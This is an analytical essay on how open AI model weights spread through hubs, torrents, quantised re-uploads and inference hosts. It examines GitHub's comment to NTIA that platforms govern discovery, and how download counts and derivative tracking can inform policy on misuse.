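# How Open Model Weights Spread, and How Monitoring Their Distribution Can Guide Mitigation

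## Open model weights and the claim about how they spread

Open-weight models are artificial intelligence models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are available for the public to download. Some developers, including Meta, Google and Mistral AI, publish the weights of at least some of their models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let people use a model only through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests and receive answers. Anyone who has the weights can copy, alter and run the model without asking its developer. How many people do this, by which routes, and whether monitoring those routes can help limit misuse became public policy questions in the United States in 2023 and 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president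 on communications policy, took them up.

### What a user downloads

A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations, and its weights are numbers used in those operations. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on examples and adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to what the developers want. For large language models, the examples run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The result is a set of files containing billions of numbers, and a person who opens them learns almost nothing about how the model will behave. GitHub (2024), which runs a platform for sharing software, compared weights to a compiled software library in its comment to NTIA. A developer can use either one just by running it on suitable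 hardware.

To run a model, a user needs the weights, a description of the architecture (the operations, their order and how the numbers are arranged), software that carries out the operations and, for text, a tokeniser, which converts words into numbers and back. The user does not need the training data or training code. Developers normally publish the architecture description and the tokeniser alongside the weights. Memory is a harder requirement to meet, because a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, several times what a consumer graphics card holds. Many users therefore rent machines from a cloud provider or use an inference host, a service that runs the model for them so that they never download it.

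An open-weight model need not be open-source. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition of open-source software for twenty-five years, requires licence terms that let anyone read, modify, redistribute and use the software for any purpose. In early 2024 it was still working out how to apply those principles to AI. Many open-weight models have narrower terms. GitHub gave the examples of Meta's Llama 2 and Falcon 180B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, whose licences allow the community to modify the models but restrict some commercial uses. In GitHub's view, open-source models bring additional benefits, but the risks are similar for all widely available weights, whatever the licence. Licence terms also do little to limit misuse because, as NTIA noted, restrictions on use can be hard to enforce.

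### How users change a model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of new examples to adapt its weights to a new task or style, or to a language that the original training neglected. The original model is called the base model, and the result is a derivative. Most fine-tuning is ordinary engineering, but it can also undo a developer's choices. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model of DNA sequences, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Center concluded that even if a developer leaves a dangerous capability out of a public model, others may still be able to add it.

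Further training can also remove safeguards. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, but that behavior is stored in the weights, which can be trained again. NTIA cited 2023 work in which Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving the model's performance.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive and produces a file as big as the original. An adapter avoids both problems. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used method, the base model's weights stay fixed. For a table of weights W with d rows and k columns, the user trains two smaller tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536, or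 1/256 as many. People can share an adapter as a small file, but the recipient also needs the base model.

Merging combines existing models. In the simplest version, each new weight is a weighted average, αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the corresponding weights of two models and α sets the mix. This averaging needs no new data, but it requires models with the same architecture and generally works best when they derive from the same base model. A merged model has at least two parents, which makes its descent harder to trace.

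Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. Rounding the 70-billion-weight model from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks it from 140 gigabytes to about 35, usually with some loss of quality. A well-equipped home computer can then run it. Pruning, which deletes some of the weights, can also shrink a model.

These techniques typically take far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to keep widening. One release can therefore lead to many files that differ in size, format, behaviour and name, so anyone measuring how far a model has spread has to decide which of them to count.

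### Why a release cannot be recalled

A copied file works as well as the original and does not depend on it. If a developer withdraws a model from a model hub (a platform, such as Hugging Face, that stores, indexes and serves model files), people who have already downloaded it keep working copies and can share them. Developers can also release models without a hub. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which downloaders supply pieces of the file to one another, so no single party controls the supply.

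Once the weights are public, the developer also can no longer see what users do. OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its closed models GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible had the weights been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. Such misuse is hard for anyone to observe with an open-weight model. NTIA made one exception that is important for monitoring. When someone modifies a model and uploads the result publicly, others can find it.

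Large and heavily used models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres, and NTIA thought this relevant to how well legal tools such as takedown requests would work. But the agency concluded overall that nobody can feasibly reverse a release, and that any restriction will do the most good on models whose weights are not yet out. GitHub agreed that no one can fully recall a model, but suggested procedures for notifying users of a recall, which would reduce harm to the extent that users heeded the notice.

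Irreversibility, though, concerns copies that people already hold. How many others will find a model and obtain a copy is a separate question, which the US government did not address when it first described the problem.

### The order and the request for comment

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Section 4.6 of the order, as published on GovInfo, gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA, 270 days to consult the public and report to the president on the risks and benefits of a particular class of models, and to recommend policy.

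To fall in the class, a model had to be a "dual-use foundation model" with "widely available" weights. Dual-use foundation models were defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (in effect, weights) and applicable in many contexts. They also had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. Examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating the discovery of software vulnerabilities for cyberattacks. The drafters didn't define "widely available" and gave only the example of weights that are "publicly posted on the Internet". Under that wording, a publicly posted model counts as widely available whether ten people or ten million have downloaded it.

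The consultation opened on 21 February 2024 with NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a request for comment with a deadline of 27 March. NTIA acknowledged that "wide availability" had no clear or agreed definition. It asked whether to define the term by level of distribution, and listed 10,000 entities, one million entities and open publication as possible cut-offs. It also asked whether anyone could regain control over weights already in circulation, at what cost and how reliably. Finally, it asked what part hosting services such as Hugging Face and GitHub should play in making such models more or less available, whether they should host models that fall short of safety standards, and who should write those standards.

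NTIA received 332 comments. It then recommended in a July 2024 report that the government monitor the risks for now and prepare to act on them, without restricting the release of weights.

### GitHub's argument

GitHub submitted its comment on the day of the deadline, under the names of Mike Linksvayer, its vice-president of developer policy, and Peter Cihon, a senior policy manager. On the third page, GitHub argues that wide availability depends on discovery, which online platforms govern. "Even for content posted publicly on the internet, the default state is obscurity," it wrote. In GitHub's view, whether weights become widely available depends on activity in the surrounding ecosystem, on distribution channels (the routes by which weights reach users) and above all on platforms where sharing can go viral. GitHub concluded that ecosystem monitoring and governance "can help inform and implement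 risk-based mitigations". Ecosystem monitoring here means systematically observing how people publish, copy, modify and use models.

In the rest of its comment, GitHub distinguished two ideas that the executive order had combined. Weights are *available* once a developer has shared them publicly, so that others can run or modify the model, but they are *widely* available only if people find them. GitHub wrote that no single metric could capture wide availability, and it suggested looking at software projects that depend on a model, discussion and links on social media, and whether popular applications include the model. It presented monitoring as a complement to testing. Tests can show what a model, or a system built on it, can do, and monitoring would show how people discover models and what happens to the models afterwards.

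GitHub also linked spread to harm, arguing that the risk of malicious use depends in part on how many people can build and deploy applications with a model. Few people have the expertise to fine-tune a model for malicious ends, and more have the programming skill to run one, but both groups are tiny compared with the public that uses finished applications. GitHub therefore wanted policymakers to look most closely at applications that let people with no technical skill use a model, particularly deepfake generators.

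NTIA quoted the paragraph from the third page in full in an endnote to the passage about Mixtral and BitTorrent. NTIA used the quotation to qualify that example, since not every model attracts so much attention on release. It did not examine the reasoning there.

GitHub had an interest in the answer. It hosts models, and NTIA had explicitly asked what services like GitHub should be required to do. In its comment, GitHub opposed government restrictions on release, based on the evidence then available, and defended its own acceptable-use policies, which it said bar developers from hosting a model modified for malicious ends. It urged close scrutiny of applications of a kind it said it did not provide. It already supplied data on AI development to the OECD and to Stanford's AI Index, and it offered to consider doing the same for government bodies, so a policy built on monitoring would make its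 knowledge more valuable. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and in one respect the argument works against GitHub's interests, because a company that describes platforms as governing discovery can expect demands that they govern it differently.

### The argument in five premises

GitHub's paragraph draws a conclusion about policy from an observation about obscurity. The reasoning has five premises when spelled out, and GitHub supports some much better than others.

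1. *Posting weights does not by itself make them widely available.* GitHub states this outright. The argument needs it because, if posting were enough, monitoring could add nothing to a list of releases.
2. *How far weights spread depends on channels, platforms and sharing.* GitHub states this too, in the stronger form that platforms govern discovery.
3. *People can observe the spread.* GitHub takes this largely for granted. It lists things to measure, and warns against relying on any one of them, but does not discuss how much copying and use would escape all of them.
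4. *The observations carry information about risk.* GitHub supplies part of this when it ties malicious use to the number of capable users. The conclusion needs something more specific, namely that a measured change in a model's spread tells an observer something about likely harm that tests of the model would not.
5. *Measures applied through the channels reduce risk at an acceptable cost.* GitHub never states this. It says only that monitoring and governance "can help". It does weigh the costs of government restrictions, which it expected to hamper lawful use while leaving models from other countries untouched, but it offers no comparable assessment of measures that platforms might take. Without one, the conclusion that governance of the ecosystem can implement worthwhile mitigations has no support.

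The words "inform" and "implement" in GitHub's conclusion involve different requirements. Monitoring can inform a decision if someone can see how the weights spread and soundly infer the risk from it. Implementing a decision through the distribution channels also requires that enough of the traffic pass through them for a measure taken there to change what a would-be misuser can obtain. A government might therefore learn a great deal from a model's download figures even if no platform can still contain the model.

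## When published weights become widely available

Under NTIA's July 2024 report, a model's weights are "widely available" once its developer has released them openly to the public, whether as a download from the internet or "through other mechanisms". The definition omits the cut-offs of 10,000 and one million recipients that the agency had raised in its request for comment. It is easy to apply, because anyone can check whether a file is public, but like the executive order's wording it ignores how many people have the file. GitHub had asked policymakers to acknowledge that availability "is not binary".

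### Four conditions

The phrase "widely available" covers at least four conditions. A model's weights file is public if anyone may download it without the developer's individual permission. People can find it if someone who wants that kind of model is likely to come across it without already knowing about it. They can obtain it if the download works in practice, which for a large model requires a live link and a connection that can carry hundreds of gigabytes. They can run it if they have enough memory, software that supports the architecture, and the skill to set it up.

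Only the first of these conditions has a yes-or-no answer. The others hold for some people but not everyone, so it is more useful to ask how many people meet all of them at once. People also don't always meet them in order. Someone who uses an inference host runs a model without obtaining it, and a developer can make a model famous before anyone outside the company is allowed to download it.

Tencent's Hy3 shows how a model can pass three tests and do badly on the fourth. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026), a summary of new models compiled from the hub's data in mid-July 2026, lists Hy3 with 299 billion weights, 807 likes and 11,800 downloads. It also lists a 27-billion-weight model with 843 likes and 633,000 downloads. The two had similar numbers of likes, but the smaller model had 54 times the downloads. At roughly one bit per weight, the smaller model takes up 3.9 gigabytes and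 runs on a laptop. Hy3 at 16 bits per weight needs about 600 gigabytes of memory, too much for any home computer. Memory may not explain the whole gap, because Hy3 had been out for only two weeks and the two models may not have been available for the same length of time. Tencent also published quantised versions of Hy3 within eleven days, so the number of people able to run it was already rising.

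Far more models fail the second condition. For *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected data on every public model repository on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. They excluded repositories less than six months old and those under 300 mebibytes, which often held no model. Of the 967,002 that remained, 66,909 had two or more likes. The other 93 per cent had at most one like each, though they were public and, as far as the filters could show, available to download. GitHub's remark that the default state of posted content is obscurity describes these models well.

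### From upload to use

Suppose a developer uploads a 70-billion-weight chat model, 140 gigabytes in size, to Hugging Face. In a comment to NTIA, Hugging Face (2024) described itself as a company based in the United States and France. Its main Chinese counterpart is ModelScope, which Alibaba launched. Visitors to Hugging Face can sort search results by downloads or likes, and Wu and colleagues note that models higher up the list are easier to discover. The site also ranks models by a trending score, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Such lists tend to reinforce themselves, since a model with many downloads appears near the top, where people choose what to download next.

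However, being obscure on a hub hides a model only from people who browse. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that downloaded the hub's public list of models, a thousand at a time, and collected 2,669,509 entries. Anyone with basic programming skills could do the same and then search the descriptions for whatever they wanted.

Many downloads happen without anyone browsing the hub. The most common library on the hub is transformers, a free software package that Hugging Face maintains. A programmer writes one line containing the model's name, and the library fetches the files and keeps a copy on the machine. Tutorials and other people's code contain these names too, so a person can download a model by running a program that somebody else wrote. Some downloads don't reflect any interest in the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM,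 a program for serving language models, whose automated tests download OPT-125M, a small and outdated model from Meta. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs for a user, now send requests to the hub too. According to the AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of a report that Hugging Face published in August, Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 44.4 per cent of that agent traffic in July.

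At 140 gigabytes, the model is still too large for most people to run at home. If it attracts interest, volunteers quantise it to about 35 gigabytes within days and upload the result under their own account names, often in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Developers do very little of this work themselves. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the hub, of which Qwen's own team published 54. According to Constellation Research, an analyst firm, the same August report names Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised builds, as the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub. Longpre and colleagues found that accounts of this type, including lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22 per cent of recent downloads. People who use these copies may never visit the original developer's page, and the copies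 stay on the hub if the developer deletes the original.

Programs for running models locally, such as LM Studio and Ollama, hide most of this from the user, who picks a model from a built-in catalogue, waits for the download and starts typing. People also discover models through these catalogues. The lmstudio-community account accounted for 16.4 per cent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, the largest share of any account, probably because LM Studio directs its users there.

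Someone without a suitable computer can use an inference host, which downloads the weights once or a few times and then serves any number of customers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told NTIA that providers offering a model through a website or API can filter harmful queries, restrict outputs, monitor for misuse and revoke access (CNAS, 2024). These controls belong to whoever runs the model, so even when the weights are public, a host can apply them to its own customers, though the original developer cannot.

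The other routes, including BitTorrent, bypass the hub. A mirror is a second site that stores copies, often for users in a country where the original is slow or blocked. Companies keep internal copies for the same reasons. People usually don't share weights in forums and chat groups, but they hear about models there and learn which version to download and how to get it working.

| Channel | Who operates it | What the operator can observe | What escapes the operator |
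|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Hugging Face; Alibaba (ModelScope) | Uploads, searches, likes, and who requests which files and when | What happens to a file after download |
| Library that fetches by name | Volunteers or companies; Hugging Face for transformers | Little directly; the requests show up in the hub's logs | Runs from a copy already on the machine |
| Quantised re-upload | Volunteers and small organisations, on a hub | Public download counts and comments for their own version | Identity and purpose of downloaders |
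| Local-use program | The program's maker | Downloads from its own catalogue, and whatever the program reports back | Prompts and answers, if the program reports nothing |
| Inference host | Cloud and specialist companies | Customer accounts, volume of use and, if it keeps them, prompts and answers | Use of the same model anywhere else |
| Mirror or internal copy | Companies, universities, individuals | Requests to that copy | Requests to all other copies |
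| Peer-to-peer network | Nobody as a whole | Any participant can see the network addresses of peers it connects to | Past transfers, and all use |
| Forum or chat group | Social media companies, moderators | Posts, replies, views and sometimes clicks on links | Whether a reader went on to download anything |

Hub operators have the widest view of copying, and their private records are better than what they publish. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal logs to count at most one download per user per day, but their public dashboard must rely on cruder counts. Even the internal logs cover only downloads from the hub. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open language model ecosystem, notes that meaningful traffic can go through ModelScope and other platforms, and that a company that downloads a model once to its own servers counts as a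 single download however many people it then serves. That company has a detailed record of use but doesn't know who else holds the weights. When someone runs a downloaded model at home, the hub may have a record of the download, but nobody else does.

GitHub's second premise, that spread depends on channels, platforms and sharing, is nearly true by definition, because every route on this map from developer to user is a channel of some kind. The stronger claim that online platforms govern how people discover models needs evidence that platforms affect which models people end up with.

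### How unequally people download

Downloads on the hub are concentrated in very few models. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models, or 0.035 per cent, accounted for 80 per cent of all downloads. Fine-tuning was also concentrated, though less sharply, with 52 of 4,121 base models accounting for 80 per cent of the fine-tuned versions. By August 2026 the hub had 2.96 million public model repositories. According to theCUBE Research, a technology analyst firm, 1.5 per cent of them accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads, while 85.6 per cent had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. Osborne, Ding and Kirk had reported nearly the same distribution in 2024, with 1 per cent of models accounting for 99 per cent of downloads, so downloads have not become more evenly spread as the hub has grown.

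The exact figures are uncertain. Longpre and colleagues counted 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in August 2025, out of 1.88 million on the hub. If, a year later, 85.6 per cent of 2.96 million models had fewer than 200, then only about 426,000 had reached that level, half as many. Lifetime downloads cannot fall, so unless a great many repositories disappeared, the two figures must have been counted differently. Longpre and colleagues also found downloads to be less concentrated, with 2,875 models making up 49.6 per cent of them, rather than 249 making up 80 per cent. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report on the state of open source, gives the same 49.6 per cent but attributes it to the top 200 models. This looks like a misreading, because the 2,875 models come from taking the 200 most downloaded in each of 265 weeks and removing the duplicates. Still, all the counts show that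 most published models are rarely downloaded and that a tiny minority account for a large share of downloads, which is enough to support GitHub's first premise.

The reasons the minority succeeds are harder to establish. Wu and colleagues compared the most popular tenth of their 66,909 models with the bottom four-fifths. The popular ones had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to GitHub and to research papers. The researchers started with 31 such features, removed the redundant ones and trained a program to predict popularity from the rest. Given one popular and one unpopular model at random, it ranked the popular one higher about 86 per cent of the time when popularity was measured by downloads. Publishers mostly control these features, which make a model easier to find and run, and this fits GitHub's account. But well-known laboratories also write thorough documentation,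 and people would download their models anyway. The program performed noticeably worse when the researchers trained it on one type of model or contributor and tested it on another, so the pattern is partly specific to each group. This kind of comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the platform's own rankings, which would require changing the rankings and measuring how downloads responded.

GitHub put particular weight on viral sharing, but the hub data give less support for that emphasis. The AI Wire reports that the 25 most downloaded models and the 25 most liked had only one model in common. No model from 2026 was among the most downloaded, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022. One of the most downloaded, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for search engines, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months and 5,156 likes. Software keeps fetching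 a model like that because programmers built it in years ago. Viral attention, by contrast, arrives at once and fades. Hugging Face's spring report, drawing on work by Choksi and colleagues, puts the average period of engagement with an open model at about six weeks. So likes follow the kind of sharing GitHub had in mind, while downloads follow it only in part. Since many downloads come from machines, neither number directly measures how many people have found a model.

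This concentration makes the ecosystem easier to monitor. A few hundred models account for most of the traffic, and a few developers account for many of those models. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Hugging Face figures of 418 million downloads that year for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, while Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion for Qwen over six months. A small staff could follow these model families closely. However, monitoring only popular models could miss harmful ones with few users. A model built for a narrow, harmful purpose may have only 150 downloads and still have reached everyone who wanted it.

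### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial research licence, and it decided each application case by case. News coverage made LLaMA easy to find, but its weights were not public. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent link to the files. Someone then proposed a change on GitHub that would add the link to Meta's own LLaMA page to save bandwidth. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but defended how it had released the model.

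On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer, published llama.cpp on GitHub. It could run the smallest LLaMA model, quantised to about 4 gigabytes, on an Apple laptop. Alpaca-LoRA, a project that appeared the same month, let people fine-tune LLaMA cheaply. Its code downloaded the base model from an unofficial copy on Hugging Face. Later in March Meta began sending copyright takedown notices. GitHub took down llama-dl, a repository containing a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, but the torrent remained available.

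The leak counts against the strong claim that platforms govern discovery. The files spread through a message board and a peer-to-peer network, without any model hub's approval. Nor were they obscure by default, because an audience was already waiting when the link appeared. The events of the following weeks are more favourable to GitHub. A torrent of unconverted files from a research laboratory was of little use to someone with an ordinary laptop. Gerganov's software and the converted copies, distributed through GitHub and Hugging Face, brought in people with less skill and cheaper machines.

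We don't know whether the takedowns reduced the number of users. They made the files less convenient to get, which matters most to people who are only mildly interested, but nobody outside the torrent had a count of who was using the model. Then in July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for public download, which removed most of the reason to look for the leaked version. After that, the LLaMA leak could no longer be used to test whether platforms can make a leaked model obscure again.

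### Mistral's releases by torrent

Mistral AI, a French company, used the same technology to release its own models. On 27 September 2023 it posted a torrent link to its first model, Mistral 7B, on the social network X, and also made the weights available on Hugging Face. On 8 December it posted a link to Mixtral 8x7B, roughly 90 gigabytes of files, without explanation. The company's announcement and its official copy on Hugging Face followed three days later.

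For those three days Mixtral was public and widely known, but there was no official software to run it. Volunteers worked out the design from a configuration file and adapted existing Llama code within about a day. Others uploaded converted copies to Hugging Face, and commercial inference hosts began offering the model so that people could use it without downloading 90 gigabytes. Mixtral became widely usable through the same channels that would have distributed it after an ordinary release.

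NTIA used Mixtral as its example of uncontrolled spread, and the release also supports GitHub's point about obscurity. Mistral distributed the files through BitTorrent, so no operator could have withdrawn them. But people still had to learn that the files existed, so Mistral posted a few lines of text on X, where followers and journalists were watching. If X had deleted the post, every copy of the weights would have remained, and other users would already have repeated the link. If an unknown person had posted the same link to a handful of followers, it would probably have reached very few people, at least until somebody with a larger audience tried the model and recommended it.

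The platforms that store a model can be entirely separate from the platforms where people hear about it, and controlling one does not give a company control over the other. GitHub's phrase "governed by online platforms" suggests more authority than any one company has. In both cases, platforms had a large effect on how quickly and easily ordinary users got a working copy, but much less effect on whether a determined person could get one.

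### The one-copy objection

The main objection to GitHub's argument rests on that last point. A capable actor who intends harm needs only one copy of the weights. Such actors read specialist forums, write programs to list a hub's contents and know how to use torrents, so they can find models that are little known to the public.

Removing copies of a model stops a user who tries one site far more often than a user who tries many. Suppose thirty sites hold copies and each removes its copy with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Someone who tries only the best-known site fails 90 per cent of the time. Someone who tries all thirty fails only if every copy is gone, which has a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Real removals are not independent, since one complaint can bring down many copies and one angry user can restore several, but the gap would remain under most adjustments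 to this assumption.

GitHub partly concedes the objection. Elsewhere in its comment, it rejects "security through obscurity" as a defence against malicious use. It also says that state actors can already train powerful models from scratch, so neither release nor obscurity makes much difference to them. Smaller groups and individuals may not be able to, and a public model could give them capabilities they would otherwise lack. A small group with one competent engineer is the difficult case, because it gains from a release and is not deterred by a low position in search results.

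Low visibility can even help an attacker who has found a dangerous model that defenders have not. GitHub compares the situation to software flaws, which governments find harder to hoard when many independent researchers are looking for them and prompting repairs.

The number of users matters a great deal for a different class of harms. If N people run a model, a fraction p of them misuse it, and each misuse does harm h, the total harm is N × p × h. Fraud, spam and sexual deepfakes fit this description reasonably well, because each case has its own victim and many of the people responsible have no special skill. Fewer users should then mean less harm. But harm will usually fall proportionally less than N, because a little inconvenience deters only the least motivated people, and p is probably higher among those who remain. The formula isn't useful for a harm that needs only one successful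 attempt, such as an engineered pathogen. That risk depends on whether anyone capable has the weights, and even a count of only 500 downloads doesn't rule that out.

The two classes also interact. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the safety organisation Concordia AI and of Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, distinguishes four tiers of actor. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and leave the weights unchanged. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can rebuild much of a model's behaviour, and the best-resourced actors have means comparable to the model developer's own. Tse and colleagues consider the links between tiers more important than any one tier. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and republish the result, and ordinary users then need only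 download it. The scarcity of people able to fine-tune a model for malicious ends is therefore less reassuring than GitHub suggested.

The hardware needed to run the largest models offers some protection. Tse and colleagues think these models mainly help well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power. The AI Wire reports GGUF builds of models with up to 2.8 trillion weights, but even at 4 bits per weight, a model that size takes up 1.4 terabytes. The protection is weaker for smaller models, and it disappears if an inference host is willing to serve a stripped version.

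A republished version has to meet the four conditions again, though. It starts under a new name with no reputation. To attract users, its makers need a title that people will search for, a quantised file that fits on a home computer, and somebody to recommend it in a forum. Each of these also makes the version easier for an observer to notice. The exception is a closed chat group, where a link can reach thousands of members without appearing on a public page.

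## Counting downloads, modified versions and use

GitHub's third premise, that people can observe how models spread, depends first on measuring how much they spread. Researchers count downloads, published derivatives, or the tokens that inference hosts process for customers. These measures record different activities, and the same model family does not lead on all of them.

### What a download is

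Hugging Face measures downloads by counting requests to its servers, whether or not they deliver a model. *Models Download Stats*, a page of its documentation, explains that because one model can consist of many files, the hub counts requests for only one kind of file per model. The default is config.json, a short file that describes the architecture. A GET request, which fetches the file, and a HEAD request, which asks only for details such as its size, count equally. A program that already has a model can therefore register a new download just by checking whether its copy is current.

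The hub can also miss real downloads. Someone who fetches only the weights may never request config.json, and the hub then doesn't count the download, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* For GGUF models, the hub instead counts every GGUF file, so copying a repository containing ten quantised versions of a model adds ten downloads.

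The public figures also do not show how many people download a model or dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, the hub counts everything that one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single dataset download. It does not group model downloads in this way. Publishers can get anonymised logs of individual requests for their own models, but only as an add-on to one of Hugging Face's enterprise plans. Anyone tracking other people's models has to use the public totals.

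Those totals sometimes change afterwards. In another forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users reported that the all-time count for several models had dropped overnight. The drop must have come from a correction or a fault in the counter, but the users could not tell which.

Download counts can misrepresent how much a model is used. A company that downloads a model once, copies it to its own servers and uses it to serve a million customers adds one to the count. An automated test that downloads the same model every hour adds 720 in a 30-day month, though nobody reads its output.

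Coding agents make such traffic harder to interpret, because an agent may fetch a model a person asked for or one it chose itself. In Hugging Face's breakdown of agent traffic for June 2026, more than a third is listed as "unknown".

### Counting each user once a day

Longpre and colleagues could correct for some of this because they had Hugging Face's internal logs, which go back to June 2020. They counted at most one download per user per day, which cuts the hourly test from 720 downloads a month to 30 but leaves the company's count at one.

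They then applied a second filter, which counts a download only if the model is less than a year old. This excludes repeated downloads of outdated models by old software. If the model in the example is two years old, the filter excludes the test's downloads, but it also excludes the company's, even though the company has a million real customers. The filter suits a study of what developers are choosing now, but an observer interested in misuse would miss older models that people still run.

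Public download counts can differ greatly from deduplicated ones. *China wins the open model race*, a news article about the study in The Decoder, prints a table that appears to come from the study's public dashboard. The table gives China 44.2 per cent of downloads of new models and the United States 27.9 per cent, a lead of about 16 percentage points. In the deduplicated data, for models created in the year to August 2025, the shares are 17.1 and 15.8 per cent, a lead of just over 1 point. Individual uploaders with no listed affiliation come first in the deduplicated data, with 33.8 per cent, and third in the table, with 13.9 per cent. The table's percentages also imply a total of about 6.1 billion downloads, whereas Longpre and colleagues count 2.2 billion across all models in five years. The two sources may cover slightly different months, but that could hardly explain gaps this large.

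To track concentration, Longpre and colleagues used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition economists compute by squaring each participant's market share and adding up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 0.1 if ten developers each have a tenth of downloads, but 0.255 if one has half and fifty others have 1 per cent each, because squaring gives large shares extra weight. By this measure, concentration among models, developers and countries fell for several years and began to rise again in 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads before late 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion prompted a surge in volunteer work. The later rise came mainly from China, whose DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14 per cent of downloads in the most recent year.

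The share of downloads going to models that companies uploaded fell from 69.2 per cent in the period up to 2022 to 37.0 per cent in 2025, while the share going to models from unaffiliated individuals rose from 16.5 to 38.7 per cent. An individual uploaded adetailer, one of the two most downloaded models on the filtered all-time list, which image-generation software uses to find faces and hands that need redrawing. A government that collected figures only from companies would therefore miss a large share of downloads. It would miss less of the underlying technology, since many individuals upload converted or fine-tuned versions of company models. Longpre and colleagues offer an alternative calculation that credits downloads of these versions to the base model's developer. This is a reasonable way to measure whose models people use, while crediting the uploader is a reasonable way to measure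 who distributes them.

Documentation has become thinner over the same period, so it is easier to count a popular model's downloads than to find out what went into it. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record details of the 2,875 most prominent models that the hub's metadata often lacked. Weighted by downloads, the share of models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3 per cent in the period up to 2022 to 39.8 per cent in 2025. The share with no documented licence rose from 17.3 to 31.2 per cent.

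Longpre and colleagues included only models that were still public when they collected the data, so any model that its uploader or the platform had already removed is missing from the entire history. This is a problem for safety monitoring, because a regulator would especially want to examine how models removed for being harmful had spread before their removal.

### Tracking the main language models

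*The ATOM Report*, published in April 2026 by Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand of Interconnects AI, covers a narrower selection of about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. It leaves out image generators and the small utility models that dominate the hub's overall totals. The report grew out of the ATOM Project, Lambert's case for more investment in American open models. Totals from different editions are not directly comparable because the list keeps growing. An earlier edition, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, tracked 1,152 models.

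Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand monthly download figures for November 2023 to 10 July 2025, covering six organisations: Meta, Alibaba's Qwen team, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft. Since then, their own program has recorded every public model's total once a day, and subtracting each day's total from the next day's gives the daily downloads. They filtered the older data for outliers but did not filter the data from August 2025 onwards. The filter's limit was 2.5 times the interquartile range, which is the gap between the lowest and highest values in the middle half of the days. In the usual form of this rule, if a model gets between 1,000 and 1,400 downloads on the middle half of days, the range is 400, and any day above 1,400 + 2.5 × 400 = 2,400 counts as an outlier.

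They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, China had 1.15 billion downloads, the United States 723 million and Europe 163 million, with each model assigned to the country or region where its developer is headquartered. A year earlier, the totals were 97, 177 and 65 million. The crossover came within weeks of the change in method, so its exact date is somewhat uncertain. The later gap of 428 million is much too wide to be explained by that change, and figures for derivatives and tokens also show China ahead.

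The three regional totals add up to 2.04 billion. A region's share has to be calculated from this total, not from the figure of more than 3 billion that the report gives for all the models on its list over the same period. China's share is then 56 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in the deduplicated data of Longpre and colleagues, which cover an earlier period and also include image models and individual uploaders. A figure for China's share of open-model downloads therefore means little without the models, period and counting rule used to calculate it.

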